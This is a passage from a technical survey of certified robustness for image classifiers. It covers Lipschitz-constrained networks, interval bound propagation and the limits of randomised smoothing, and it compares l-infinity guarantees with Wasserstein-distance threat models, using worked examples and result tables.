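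$$L_\infty \;\le\; \|W_n\|_\infty \cdots \|W_2\|_\infty\,\|W_1\|_\infty .$$

The earlier interval example, where a second layer adds the ReLU units h and k, shows how loose this can be. Its weight matrices are

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -2 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both rows of W₁ have an absolute sum of 3 and the single row of W₂ has an absolute sum of 2, so the product is 6. But when both units are active, their changes cancel and the output stays constant. When only one is active, the output changes by at most three times the input change, so the true constant is 3.

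The product bound gets looser with depth. Ten chained copies of the two-layer network for |x| still compute |x|, whose Lipschitz constant is 1, but their product bound is 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

Huster and colleagues also examined a method that bounds two neighbouring layers together. It computes the combined matrix for every pattern of active and inactive ReLUs and takes the largest norm. This gives exactly 3 for the example above and 1 for |x|. The number of patterns doubles with every unit, so in practice the method uses a tractable relaxation. It certified digit classifiers better than the product did. But it counts patterns that no input can produce, and its bound can become arbitrarily loose for functions that bend back and forth many times.

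### What ReLU networks lose

The simplest 1-Lipschitz design keeps every absolute row sum at or below 1. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2019) does this by replacing any row that exceeds the limit with the nearest row that satisfies it. For example, (0.8, −0.5, 0.1) becomes (0.65, −0.35, 0). A Lipschitz constant of 1 does not by itself restrict the labels a network can assign, because multiplying the final scores by K gives a K-Lipschitz network with the same labels.

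ReLU networks under this limit can't compute some very simple 1-Lipschitz functions, such as |x|. The two-layer network for |x| has a row sum of 2 in its second layer. With a row sum of 1, it can compute only |x|/2.

Huster and colleagues proved that no ReLU network can represent |x| with a product bound below 2. They follow the network's slope along a straight line through the input space, add up all the changes in that slope, and then add the size of the slope at each end. They showed that this total is at most twice the network's product bound. For |x|, the slope changes by 2, from −1 to 1, and each end adds 1, so the total is 4 and the product bound must be at least 2. The sine function is also 1-Lipschitz, but its slope never stops changing, so no network with a finite product bound can approximate it closely everywhere.

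They saw signs of this in their experiments on handwritten digits. The certificates were about as weak on the training images as on new ones, which suggests the networks were too inflexible to fit the data well. Adding layers helped little, and networks with more than two layers were hard to train with the l-infinity penalty. They still thought Lipschitz bounds could support a strong defence, but only with a family of networks that could represent any Lipschitz function with a tight bound.

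Anil and colleagues traced the problem to gradients. As a gradient passes back through a 1-Lipschitz network, each layer preserves or shrinks its size, so a function with a slope of 1 everywhere needs every layer to preserve it. A ReLU does so only while its input is positive, and a network whose ReLUs are always active is a linear function. Their proof uses the l2 norm and covers all non-decreasing activations that act on one value at a time. When they limited a ReLU digit classifier to an l2 Lipschitz constant of 10, it reached only about 8.

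### Sorting instead of clipping

The GroupSort activation divides a layer's values into groups and sorts each group. With groups of two, it is called MaxMin and outputs the larger and smaller value of each pair. Sorting reorders the values without discarding any, so gradients keep their size.

Sorting is also 1-Lipschitz in the l-infinity norm. If every value in a list moves by at most ε, the k largest values all end up no more than ε below the old k-th largest, so the new k-th largest is at most ε lower. The same argument, starting from the smallest values, shows that it is at most ε higher.

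MaxMin computes |x| easily. The first layer produces x and −x, MaxMin returns |x| and −|x|, and the last layer keeps |x|. All the absolute row sums are 1. More generally, Anil and colleagues proved that MaxMin networks with absolute row sums limited to 1 can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded region as closely as desired. The key step is to run two networks side by side and sort their outputs, which gives a new 1-Lipschitz network that computes the maximum or minimum of the two. Repeating this step enough times, starting from simple linear functions, can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function on the region.

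The theorem doesn't limit how large the network may be. The same researchers trained l2-constrained networks to reproduce cones of slope 1 with 512 inputs, and scored the fit, with 1 being perfect. With three layers, ReLU scored 0.46, MaxMin 0.72, and sorting the entire layer 1.00. With seven layers, MaxMin rose to 0.88 and ReLU only to 0.49. However, sorting whole layers is slower, and the networks are often harder to train.

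On MNIST, MaxMin networks had better accuracy and larger margins than ReLU networks under the same l-infinity constraint. The guarantees were still weak, with certified accuracy of 79% at a budget of 0.1 and 2% at 0.3.

### Neurons that measure distance

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying ℓ∞ Robustness using Neural Networks with ℓ∞-dist Neurons*, dropped the weighted sum altogether. Each of their neurons stores a point w and outputs the input's l-infinity distance from it, plus a bias:

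$$u(x) = \|x - w\|_\infty + b .$$

The proof that this is 1-Lipschitz takes one line. By the triangle inequality, the distance from x to w is at most the distance from x to x′ plus the distance from x′ to w, and the same holds with x and x′ swapped, so

$$|u(x) - u(x')| = \big|\,\|x-w\|_\infty - \|x'-w\|_\infty\big| \;\le\; \|x - x'\|_\infty .$$

If an input change of l-infinity size ε changes no neuron's output in a layer by more than ε, the layer's output also changes by at most ε in l-infinity. The next layer therefore receives a change no larger than the one that entered the network, and the same holds for every later layer. This is special to l-infinity. A neuron that measures l2 distance is 1-Lipschitz in l2, but when the outputs of n such neurons each change by ε, the layer's output changes by √n times ε in l2.

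A small distance means a good match, so the network negates the outputs of its last layer to get class scores. With L = 1, the certified radius is half the margin, and computing it takes one forward pass.

Training was harder, because the gradient of an l-infinity distance is zero for nearly all the weights. When Zhang and colleagues trained the networks directly, less than 1% of the parameters changed in a full pass through the data. They instead began with p-norm distances at p = 8, raised p gradually to 1,000, and switched to the l-infinity distance for the last few passes. Batch normalisation, a standard step, shifts and rescales each layer's values, but they kept only the shift because rescaling would change the Lipschitz constant.

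On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, the distance network reached a certified accuracy of 92.6%, compared with 2% for MaxMin. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, it reached 33.3%, or 35.4% with a small ordinary network on top. The previous record was 33.4%.

### Why averages fail and maxima work

MaxMin and distance networks can both approximate any 1-Lipschitz function, so the theory so far didn't explain why one did so much better. A year later, the same group offered an explanation in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), based on how well each design can represent Boolean functions, such as AND and OR, whose inputs are all 0 or 1.

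Any two different black-and-white images are 1 apart in the l-infinity norm, so a 1-Lipschitz classifier that compares an image with the nearest known one can label them all with a certified radius of 0.5. Standard Lipschitz networks, whose layers have row sums of at most 1 and whose activations act on one value at a time, cannot always do this. For every non-constant function that depends only on how many pixels are 1, there is a dataset on which no such network achieves a certified radius above 1/(2d), where d is the number of pixels.

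The OR function shows why. Take an all-black image, labelled 0, and the d images that have exactly one white pixel, labelled 1.

1. Turning pixel i white changes the input of a first-layer unit by its weight w_i. The absolute weights sum to at most 1, so the average change over the d images is at most 1/d.
2. An activation never enlarges a change, and each later unit takes another weighted sum with absolute weights of at most 1 in total. The average change therefore stays at or below 1/d all the way to the class scores.
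3. To label every image correctly with a margin of m, the gap between the two scores must shift by at least 2m for each of the d images. Two scores that each change by at most 1/d on average can shift the gap by only 2/d. So m is at most 1/d, and the radius m/2 is at most 1/(2d).

For an MNIST-sized image with 784 pixels, this limit is about 0.0006, a sixth of the smallest brightness change the image format can store. The network's depth and width don't affect the limit.

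The argument also holds for activations that preserve gradients, such as |x|, so lost gradients can't be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues blame the weighted sums. With a row sum of 1, a layer can take an average of its inputs, which hardly notices a single pixel, but OR needs a maximum. Distance neurons can compute one. If w is −c in every coordinate and the bias is −c, with c large enough, then

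$$\max_i |x_i + c| - c = \max_i x_i .$$

The 2022 paper proves that two layers of distance neurons can represent every Boolean function exactly. MaxMin networks compare values only in pairs, so they need more than ten layers to find the maximum of 784 inputs, and for some Boolean functions they need a depth proportional to the number of inputs. Earlier MaxMin networks had at most four layers.

The paper's own design, SortNet, combines the two ideas. Each neuron adds its own bias vector to the input, takes absolute values, sorts them from largest to smallest, and returns a weighted sum, with weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. Putting all the weight on the largest value gives a distance neuron. To avoid sorting thousands of values for every neuron during training, the practical version uses weights that fall geometrically: 1 − ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ², and so on. Training can then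 drop each value at random with probability ρ and take the maximum of the rest. The k-th largest value is that maximum only if it is kept and the k − 1 larger ones are dropped, which has probability (1 − ρ)ρ^(k−1), the same as its weight. So the random maximum equals the weighted sum on average.

SortNet reached a certified accuracy of 40.39% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and the same network scored 41.50% under a 100-step PGD attack. A better attack could lower the second figure by at most 1.11 points, so the certificate is almost exact across the test set. The low certified accuracy therefore reflects the network's actual robustness.

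### Interval bound propagation

The main alternative, interval bound propagation (IBP), starts from ordinary ReLU networks. It passes each pixel's range of values through the network layer by layer, as in the earlier example with h and k, and checks whether the correct class still scores highest in the worst case.

An interval bound is never wider than the product bound, because each layer multiplies the width of the widest interval by at most the layer's operator norm. The two bounds were equal in the earlier example, where the final range was 0.6 ± 0.18 and the product bound was 6 × 0.03 = 0.18. When a ReLU stays inactive over the whole budget, IBP gives its output a width of zero and the interval bound shrinks, while the product bound stays the same for every image.

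Researchers include the worst-case loss from IBP in the training objective, which favours weights that keep the intervals narrow. Training with tighter bounds has consistently given worse results, possibly because they make the objective less smooth and harder to optimise. The leading methods now mix the IBP loss with adversarial training, then check the finished network with a slower, more precise verifier.

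*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) gives a recent example, AD-CERT. The method first trains a "teacher" network adversarially. A "student" of the same design then receives attacked images and learns to match the teacher's answers on the unaltered versions, while the IBP loss keeps the student certifiable. The table compares the two networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

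| Network | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| Student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The verifier couldn't certify the teacher on any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds per image, even though the teacher withstands attacks better than the student. Making the network certifiable lowered clean accuracy by about 20 points and accuracy under attack by about 5 points.

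Progress at this budget has been slow. Plain IBP trained with up-to-date settings reaches 35.28%, and SortNet's 40.39% from 2022 was still the highest figure in the comparison by Melis and colleagues. At 2/255, AD-CERT certifies 65.08% of images, ahead of SortNet at 56.94% and plain IBP at 55.99%.

### Randomised smoothing and its barrier

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, often 100,000 of them, classifies each one and returns the most common label. A small change to the image shifts the votes only slightly, so a large enough majority can't be overturned. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that the label is safe within an l2 radius of

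$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\Big),$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the vote shares of the top two classes and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In practice the guarantee holds with high probability, because the shares come from a sample.

With σ = 0.5 and a vote of 90% to 10%, the radius is 0.64. The simplest way to turn this into an l-infinity guarantee is to divide by √d. This gives 2.9/255 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.4/255 for a 224 by 224 colour image, which is less than the 1/255 step between adjacent 8-bit pixel values.

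Three papers from 2020 showed that other kinds of noise do little better. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) gives a short argument that covers noise drawn independently for each pixel. Suppose the underlying classifier looks only at the sum of all d pixel values. An attacker who raises every pixel by ε raises the sum by dε. The random noise mostly cancels in the sum, leaving a standard deviation of only σ√d. The attack therefore changes the sum by as much as the noise typically does once ε is around σ/√d, so a guarantee that holds for every classifier can't have a much larger radius.

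*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) extended the result to any noise distribution, including noise correlated between pixels. It proved that, for a fixed l-infinity radius, the noise variance in at least 99% of the pixels must grow in proportion to d. Dividing the l2 radius by √d is therefore close to the best that smoothing can do. Yang and colleagues proved a similar limit the same year, according to Zhang and colleagues.

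Certifying 8/255 on CIFAR-10 with the same 90% majority would require enough noise to hide the image, with σ at about 1.36, more than the full range from black to white. For a 224 by 224 image at 4/255, σ would have to be about 4.7. These theorems apply to certificates that use only the vote shares and must hold for every possible classifier, so they do not rule out a method that uses more information about the classifier it smooths.

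### Certified accuracy in the two norms

Most tests under attack use the l-infinity norm, but certification often uses l2. Smoothing with Gaussian noise naturally gives l2 guarantees, and much of the work on Lipschitz networks also uses l2.

One reason is that the l2 product bound can be tight. Rotations and other orthogonal matrices preserve every vector's l2 length, so a network can mix its inputs thoroughly without changing the size of any perturbation. But the only square matrices that preserve every vector's l-infinity norm are those that just reorder the entries or flip their signs. A 45-degree rotation, for instance, can turn (1, 1) into (0, 1.41), which increases the l-infinity norm from 1 to 1.41.

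*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses orthogonal matrices to build l2-Lipschitz networks with up to two billion parameters. Each training update keeps the matrices orthogonal, and the network combines neighbouring parts of the image by shifting values sideways, which also preserves l2 length. The table lists LipNeXt's results beside leading l-infinity ones.

| Images | Budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified | Same network under attack |
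|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 2/255 | AD-CERT (2026) | 79.2% | 65.1% | 68.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 8/255 | SortNet (2022) | 54.8% | 40.4% | 41.5% |
| TinyImageNet | l-infinity, 1/255 | AD-CERT (2026) | 40.1% | 28.2% | 31.1% |
| ImageNet at 64 by 64 | l-infinity, 1/255 | SortNet (2022) | 14.8% | 9.5% | 11.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 36/255 | LipNeXt (2026) | 92.7% | 81.7% | – |
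| CIFAR-10 | l2, 108/255 | LipNeXt (2026) | 92.7% | 55.8% | – |
| ImageNet | l2, 36/255 | LipNeXt (2026) | 57.0% | 41.2% | – |
| ImageNet | l2, 1 | LipNeXt (2026) | 41.0% | 22.4% | – |

(The attack was AutoAttack for AD-CERT and PGD for SortNet. The CIFAR-10 figures for LipNeXt include extra training images from a generative model. Without them, the best certified accuracy at 36/255 was 73.2%.)

Smoothing can reach larger radii. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports certified accuracies of 44.3% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.75 and 32.7% on ImageNet at a radius of 1.5. These radii are apparently measured in l2.

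The l2 scores are much higher, but they are measured at small budgets. An l2 budget of 36/255 allows a total change of 0.14 across the whole image, which on CIFAR-10 covers every l-infinity perturbation only up to 0.65/255. By the equal-volume rule, 36/255 corresponds to an l-infinity budget of about 1.3/255, and 108/255 to about 4/255. Ordered by these equivalent budgets, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 81.7% at 1.3/255 to 65.1% at 2/255, 55.8% at 4/255 and 40.4% at 8/255. The comparison is rough because the networks and training data differ, but it gives little sign that l2 certification is far ahead at comparable budgets.

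The gap between certified and tested robustness is much larger. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the best network in Bunzel's count has 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, nearly 35 points more than SortNet can certify. On ImageNet, the tested record is about 71% at 4/255, while SortNet certifies 9.5% at 1/255 on smaller images. Loose proofs explain only part of the gap. SortNet misclassifies 45% of unperturbed CIFAR-10 images, so even a perfect certificate could cover only 55%, well below the tested record.

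## How does the Wasserstein distance between images relate to the l-infinity norm?

The l-infinity, l1 and l2 norms all compare two images value by value, regardless of where the pixels are, so shuffling the pixels of both images in the same way leaves these distances unchanged. The Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance, depends on position. It treats brightness like sand and measures the least work needed to rearrange one image into the other. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) used it to define a threat model in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*.

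### Moving intensity between pixels

Take two images x and z with no negative values and the same total intensity. A transport plan Π lists the amount Π_ij that moves from pixel i to pixel j, and a cost matrix C gives the price C_ij of moving one unit that far. The price is usually the straight-line distance in pixels. The plan has to use up all the intensity in x and produce exactly z, and the distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

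$$W(x,z) = \min_{\Pi \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij}\,C_{ij} \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_j \Pi_{ij} = x_i \;\text{ and }\; \sum_i \Pi_{ij} = z_j .$$

Moving half a unit of intensity by four pixels counts as 2, the same as moving two units by one pixel. Intensity that stays where it is counts as 0.

Wong and colleagues first divide each image by its total intensity, so that the values sum to 1. A Wasserstein budget of 0.1 then lets an attacker move 10% of the image's intensity by one pixel, or 5% by two. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Wang and Yu, 2020) expresses the same limit as a total transport cost, T, of at most the budget times the image's total intensity, S. The Wasserstein budget therefore limits T/S.

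Wong and colleagues illustrate how the Wasserstein distance differs from the l-infinity norm by changing a six-pixel image in two ways. One change shifts the image one pixel to the right, and the other makes every pixel greyer. If the six pixels form a row with three white pixels on the left, the original image is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0).

| Change | New row | l-infinity size | Total transport cost |
|---|---|---|---|
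| Shift one pixel right | 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Grey by 0.1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Grey by 0.4 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4 | 3.6 |

The shift has the largest possible l-infinity size, yet no intensity needs to move more than one pixel. In the greyed rows, intensity has to move three pixels, halfway across the picture. *Wasserstein Smoothing* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) shows that the Wasserstein distance for a single row can be computed simply by adding up the intensity that must cross each gap between neighbouring pixels. Greying by 0.1 sends 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 across the five gaps, for a total of 0.9.

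With only six pixels, greying has to be fairly strong before it changes the image more in Wasserstein distance than the shift does. In a row of 32 pixels, half white and half black, the shift produces a distance of 16, and greying by just 0.1 produces a distance of 25.6.

### Why the distance suits images, and its oddities

People barely notice a slight shift in an image, but it can change many pixel values by a large amount. Wong and colleagues chose the Wasserstein distance because it naturally covers changes such as translation, rotation, scaling and distortion. Levine and Feizi add that moving pixel intensity a short distance is less noticeable than moving the same amount farther. Comparing images this way is much older than adversarial examples, and computer-vision researchers were using it for image retrieval around 2000.

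*Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (Hu, Salman and colleagues, 2020) measures how the Wasserstein distance responds to ordinary image changes. Shifting CIFAR-10 images by 5%, 10% and 20% of their width gave average Wasserstein distances of 1.0, 2.0 and 3.7, nearly in proportion to the shift. The l2 distance only doubled over the same range. Rotations of 5, 10 and 20 degrees gave Wasserstein distances of 0.8, 1.6 and 2.8.

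Attack experiments use small Wasserstein budgets. Wu and colleagues attack CIFAR-10 networks with budgets of up to 0.005, but an image shifted by one pixel has a Wasserstein distance of about 1 from the original, because all its intensity moves by one pixel. The budget would have to be about 200 times larger to include this shift. A network that resists every Wasserstein change of up to 0.005 is therefore not guaranteed to resist the translations that motivated the distance.

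Brightness causes a different problem, because Wong and colleagues divide each image by its total intensity before comparing them, so a dimmed image is at distance zero from the original. Hu and colleagues divided the pixel values of MNIST digits by 30, and a network trained to resist Wasserstein attacks misclassified 86% of them. They fixed the definition by requiring both images to have the same total intensity, which the attack algorithm of Wong and colleagues already did in practice. But under the corrected definition, an attacker with any budget can't brighten one pixel by even a single step without darkening another. The budget also limits T/S, so a photograph with half the total intensity allows half as much transport.

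For colour images, the Wasserstein distance needs a further convention. Wong and colleagues let intensity move only within its own colour channel, and Hu and colleagues normalise red, green and blue separately. An attacker can therefore shift the red part of an edge to the left and the green part to the right, leaving coloured fringes, while staying within a small Wasserstein distance of the original. The attacker can't give the whole picture a faint red tint, because the total amount of red can't change.

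Clipping pixel values to the range from 0 to 1 is harmless under an l-infinity budget, but Wu and colleagues point out that it removes intensity from the image, which leaves the Wasserstein distance undefined. When Hu and colleagues clipped the results of their stronger attack, the images exceeded the Wasserstein budget by 50% on average.

### What an l-infinity guarantee implies

The relations between the distances follow from elementary reasoning about the transport plan. Suppose a plan moves M units of intensity in total. Each unit travels at least one pixel, so M is at most T. A pixel's value changes by the intensity it receives minus the intensity it gives up, and neither amount can exceed M. Each moved unit also adds at most 2 to the l1 norm of the change, 1 where it leaves and 1 where it arrives. Therefore

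$$\|z-x\|_\infty \le T \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|z-x\|_1 \le 2T .$$

Levine and Feizi publish the l1 relation. The l2 norm is at most √2 T, because its square is at most the product of the l1 and l-infinity norms. An attacker who moves T units from one pixel to its neighbour reaches all three limits, so the bounds can't be tightened without further assumptions.

A certificate against l-infinity changes of up to 8/255 therefore also covers every transport plan with a total cost of up to 8/255, or 0.031. The average pixel value in CIFAR-10 is about 0.47, so the 3,072 values of a typical image sum to about 1,450. Dividing gives a guaranteed Wasserstein budget of

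$$\frac{0.0314}{1450} \approx 0.00002 ,$$

about 230 times smaller than 0.005. In practical terms, the guarantee covers moving eight brightness steps from one pixel to the next.

A larger l-infinity certificate would not help much. A Wasserstein budget of 0.005 allows a total transport cost of 0.005 × 1,450, or 7.25, which is enough to turn seven black values fully white with intensity from their neighbours. To cover all such changes, an l-infinity certificate would need a radius of 1, which includes every possible image. An l1 certificate would need a radius of 14.5, an average change of only about 1.2 brightness steps per value over the whole image.

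This is also why interval methods fail. As Wong and colleagues explain, a small Wasserstein perturbation can empty a pixel into its neighbours or fill it from them, so each pixel's possible values span nearly the full range from 0 to 1. Interval bound propagation starts from these separate ranges and ignores the fact that the attacker can fill or empty only a few pixels at once.

### What an l-infinity change costs in transport

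For a given l-infinity norm, the Wasserstein distance between an image and its perturbed copy depends on the pattern of the change. Suppose an attacker raises half the values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 and lowers the other half by 8/255, without pushing any value out of range. The change moves about 48.2 units of intensity (1,536 × 0.0314).

In a checkerboard pattern, each darkened pixel has a brightened neighbour, so each unit of brightness moves one pixel and the Wasserstein distance is 48.2/1,450, or 0.033. If the attacker instead darkens the left half of the image and brightens the right half, each unit moves 16 pixels on average, and the distance is 771/1,450, or 0.53. The two perturbations have the same size in every p-norm, but the second has sixteen times the Wasserstein distance of the first.

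Even the checkerboard's Wasserstein distance is more than six times a budget of 0.005. A Wasserstein certificate would have to reach at least 0.53 to cover all changes of up to 8/255 that keep the total intensity fixed, and it would still not cover changes in overall brightness. The l-infinity attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.031 but can move far more intensity in total than the Wasserstein attacker, who can concentrate the whole budget in one spot.

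### Sensitivity to moved intensity

These comparisons describe the worst network consistent with an l-infinity guarantee. A particular network may do much better, depending on its gradient. Write ∂_i g for the rate at which a score g changes with pixel value i. Moving a small amount m from pixel i to pixel j lowers the first value and raises the second, so to first order the score changes by m(∂_j g − ∂_i g). The cost is m times the distance d_ij between the pixels. The greatest change per unit of transport cost is therefore

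$$\max_{i \ne j} \frac{\partial_j g - \partial_i g}{d_{ij}} ,$$

where i and j belong to the same colour channel. A transport plan is a collection of such moves, so no plan with a total cost of T can change the score by more than T times this number, to first order.

The expression measures how smooth the gradient is across the image. If the gradient varies slowly from one pixel to the next, moving intensity a short way has little effect, even if the gradient is large. If distance is measured in horizontal and vertical steps, only neighbouring pixels need to be compared. The gradient difference between two distant pixels is the sum of the differences along a shortest path between them, so the difference per step can't exceed the largest difference between neighbours. Using straight-line distance changes the result by a factor of at most √2.

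Sensitivity to l-infinity changes depends instead on the gradient's l1 norm, which is unaffected by pixel position. The table compares the two sensitivities for four linear scores on a CIFAR-10 image. Each score has 3,072 weights with a combined l1 norm of 30.7 and is just far enough from its decision threshold to tolerate l-infinity changes of up to 8/255. The last column shows the Wasserstein budget each score is guaranteed to withstand.

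| Pattern of weights | Largest weight | Score change per unit of transport | Guaranteed Wasserstein budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same everywhere | 0.01 | 0 | unlimited |
| Smooth ramp from left to right | 0.019 | 0.00125 | 0.53 |
| Checkerboard of +0.01 and −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.033 |
| All on two neighbours, with opposite signs | 15.4 | 30.7 | 0.00002 |

All four scores are equally robust in the l-infinity norm. The first depends only on total brightness, so rearranging intensity doesn't change it. Only the last is as fragile as the general guarantee allows. Even the checkerboard withstands more than six times the 0.005 budget, because its gradient is spread over so many values that no single move changes the score much. An l-infinity-robust network could therefore resist Wasserstein attacks quite well, but its l-infinity robustness alone doesn't ensure this.

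Adversarial training with a small l-infinity budget ε roughly minimises the ordinary loss plus ε times the l1 norm of the loss gradient. Reducing this norm limits Wasserstein sensitivity, because the difference between two gradient entries can't exceed the sum of their absolute values. But the penalty doesn't depend on how the gradient is arranged across the image, and a gradient concentrated on two pixels has the same penalty as a spread-out one with the same l1 norm. If trained networks have smooth gradients, something else must cause this, such as their architecture or the regularities of natural images.

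Robustness to l1 changes is more closely related to Wasserstein robustness than l-infinity robustness is. The l1 Lipschitz constant depends on the gradient entry that is largest in magnitude, since l1 and l-infinity are dual norms. Two entries can differ by at most twice that magnitude, so Wasserstein sensitivity is at most twice the l1 constant. Low Wasserstein sensitivity doesn't guarantee a small l1 constant, because a smooth gradient can have large entries.

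The linear calculation also ignores the fact that an attacker can't remove more intensity from a pixel than it holds. Wu and colleagues account for this when they solve the linear version of the attack. In effect, the attack moves each pixel's intensity to wherever the increase in loss, minus a fixed penalty per pixel travelled, is greatest. The algorithm adjusts the penalty until the total intensity moved, weighted by distance, fits the attack's limit, and most pixels' intensity stays where it is.

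This explains a disagreement about what Wasserstein perturbations look like. Wong and colleagues found that their perturbations followed the shapes of objects, and took this as a sign that the distance captures the structure of images. Wu and colleagues found that more accurate attacks move only a few pixels. They could reproduce the object shapes by increasing the entropy term, which makes the optimisation easier by spreading the transport out, so the shapes were largely a product of the approximation.

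### Certificates from flows

Levine and Feizi made the link to l1 exact. Instead of listing every journey from one pixel to another, they describe a change by the net flow of intensity between each pair of neighbours. This needs about two numbers per pixel, while a full transport plan needs one for every pair of pixels. They proved that, with horizontal and vertical steps as the distance, the total transport cost is the smallest l1 norm of any flow that turns one image into the other:

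$$W(x,z) = \min\big\{\|\phi\|_1 : \text{the flow } \phi \text{ turns } x \text{ into } z\big\} .$$

A Wasserstein attack on the image is thus an l1 attack on the flow. The derivative of the score with respect to the flow between two neighbouring pixels is the difference between their gradient entries. The dual of the l1 norm is the l-infinity norm, which takes the largest of these differences in absolute value, as in the formula for sensitivity.

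Wegel, Assion and colleagues (2021) used this in *A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness* to apply existing l1 certification tools. Turning a flow into an image takes only additions and subtractions, so they could merge this step into a network's first layer and run the l1 tools on the result. For a linear classifier, the certified radius is the margin divided by the largest difference between neighbouring weights. Excluding flows that would create negative pixel values made the certificate about 1.6 times larger in one linear example. On a three-layer digit classifier, their certified radii were roughly four times those from the smoothing method of Levine and Feizi. Wegel and colleagues note that their approach scales poorly to deep networks.

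Levine and Feizi themselves used randomised smoothing with noise in the flows. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the top class receives a share p of the votes, the certified radius is

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{4}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p} .$$

Adding noise directly to the pixels and converting the l1 guarantee gives a formula only √2 times worse than the one for flow noise. In practice the gap was larger. At the best noise levels tested on MNIST, the median certified radius was 0.0132 with flow noise and 0.0062 with pixel noise.

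Their explanation is that flow noise preserves more of the image. Suppose a classifier relies on the total intensity in a patch of k by k pixels. Independent pixel noise gives this total a variance of k²σ². A flow between two pixels inside the patch leaves the total unchanged, so only flows across the patch's edge contribute to the variance, which is 4kσ². For a patch 16 pixels wide, that is 64σ² instead of 256σ².

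On CIFAR-10, smoothing the flows gave a best median certified radius of 0.000223. The AD-CERT network certifies 65% of CIFAR-10 images against l-infinity changes of up to 2/255, which converts to a Wasserstein radius of about 0.000005. The radius from smoothing the flows is roughly 40 times larger, but still less than a twentieth of 0.005.

### Wasserstein distance between datasets

In the literature, "Wasserstein robustness" often refers to distributionally robust optimisation, where the distance compares two distributions of data, such as the original test set and an altered one, rather than two images. The transport plan moves whole images within the space of all possible images, and the length of each move is an ordinary distance, often a p-norm, between the original image and its altered version.

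One version of this distance is closely tied to adversarial examples. The ∞-Wasserstein distance, W_∞, limits the furthest that any image moves. As *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) puts it informally, a distribution Q lies within ε of the original distribution P if one can produce Q by moving each point by at most ε. If the l-infinity norm measures these movements and labels stay fixed, then

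$$\mathbb{E}_{P}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \text{loss}(x+\delta, y)\Big] \;=\; \sup_{W_\infty(P,Q)\le\varepsilon} \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\text{loss}(x,y)\big] .$$

The left-hand side is the adversarial risk, which adversarial training tries to minimise. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) proves the equality for losses that are continuous or take finitely many values, and *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) uses it to analyse adversarial training on poisoned data. Moving every image to its worst position within the budget produces one of the allowed distributions, so the right-hand side is at least as large as the left. Conversely, no image in an allowed distribution has moved further than ε, so its loss can't exceed the worst loss within its budget. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) makes such definitions rigorous, since earlier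 versions differed in subtle ways and some were not mathematically sound.

The equality doesn't show that l-infinity-robust networks resist small movements of intensity within a picture, because the formula doesn't include pixel positions. W_∞ takes the largest movement over all images, while the l-infinity norm takes the largest change over all values in one image. If the Wasserstein distance between images replaced the l-infinity norm on both sides, the equality would describe the attacks of Wong and colleagues, but it still wouldn't compare those attacks with l-infinity attacks.

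Other Wasserstein distances between datasets limit the average movement instead of the largest, which gives the attacker more freedom. Suppose a network has four test images, and the smallest l-infinity changes that fool it are 4/255, 6/255, 12/255 and 20/255. An attacker who may change each image by up to 8/255 fools it on the first two, leaving 50% robust accuracy. If 8/255 limits only the average change, the attacker has 32/255 to divide among the four images. Fooling the network on the first three takes 22/255, and the remaining 10/255 is enough to move half of the fourth image's probability mass. Robust accuracy falls to 12.5%.

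Recent attacks exploit this freedom. *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) uses a loss that leaves misclassified images alone, so the attacker can use the budget on images that are still classified correctly. In *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) first search for nearby misclassified versions of each image, then work out how much weight to move to each version. With a limit on the average squared movement, their attack produced the lowest accuracy on every network they tested.

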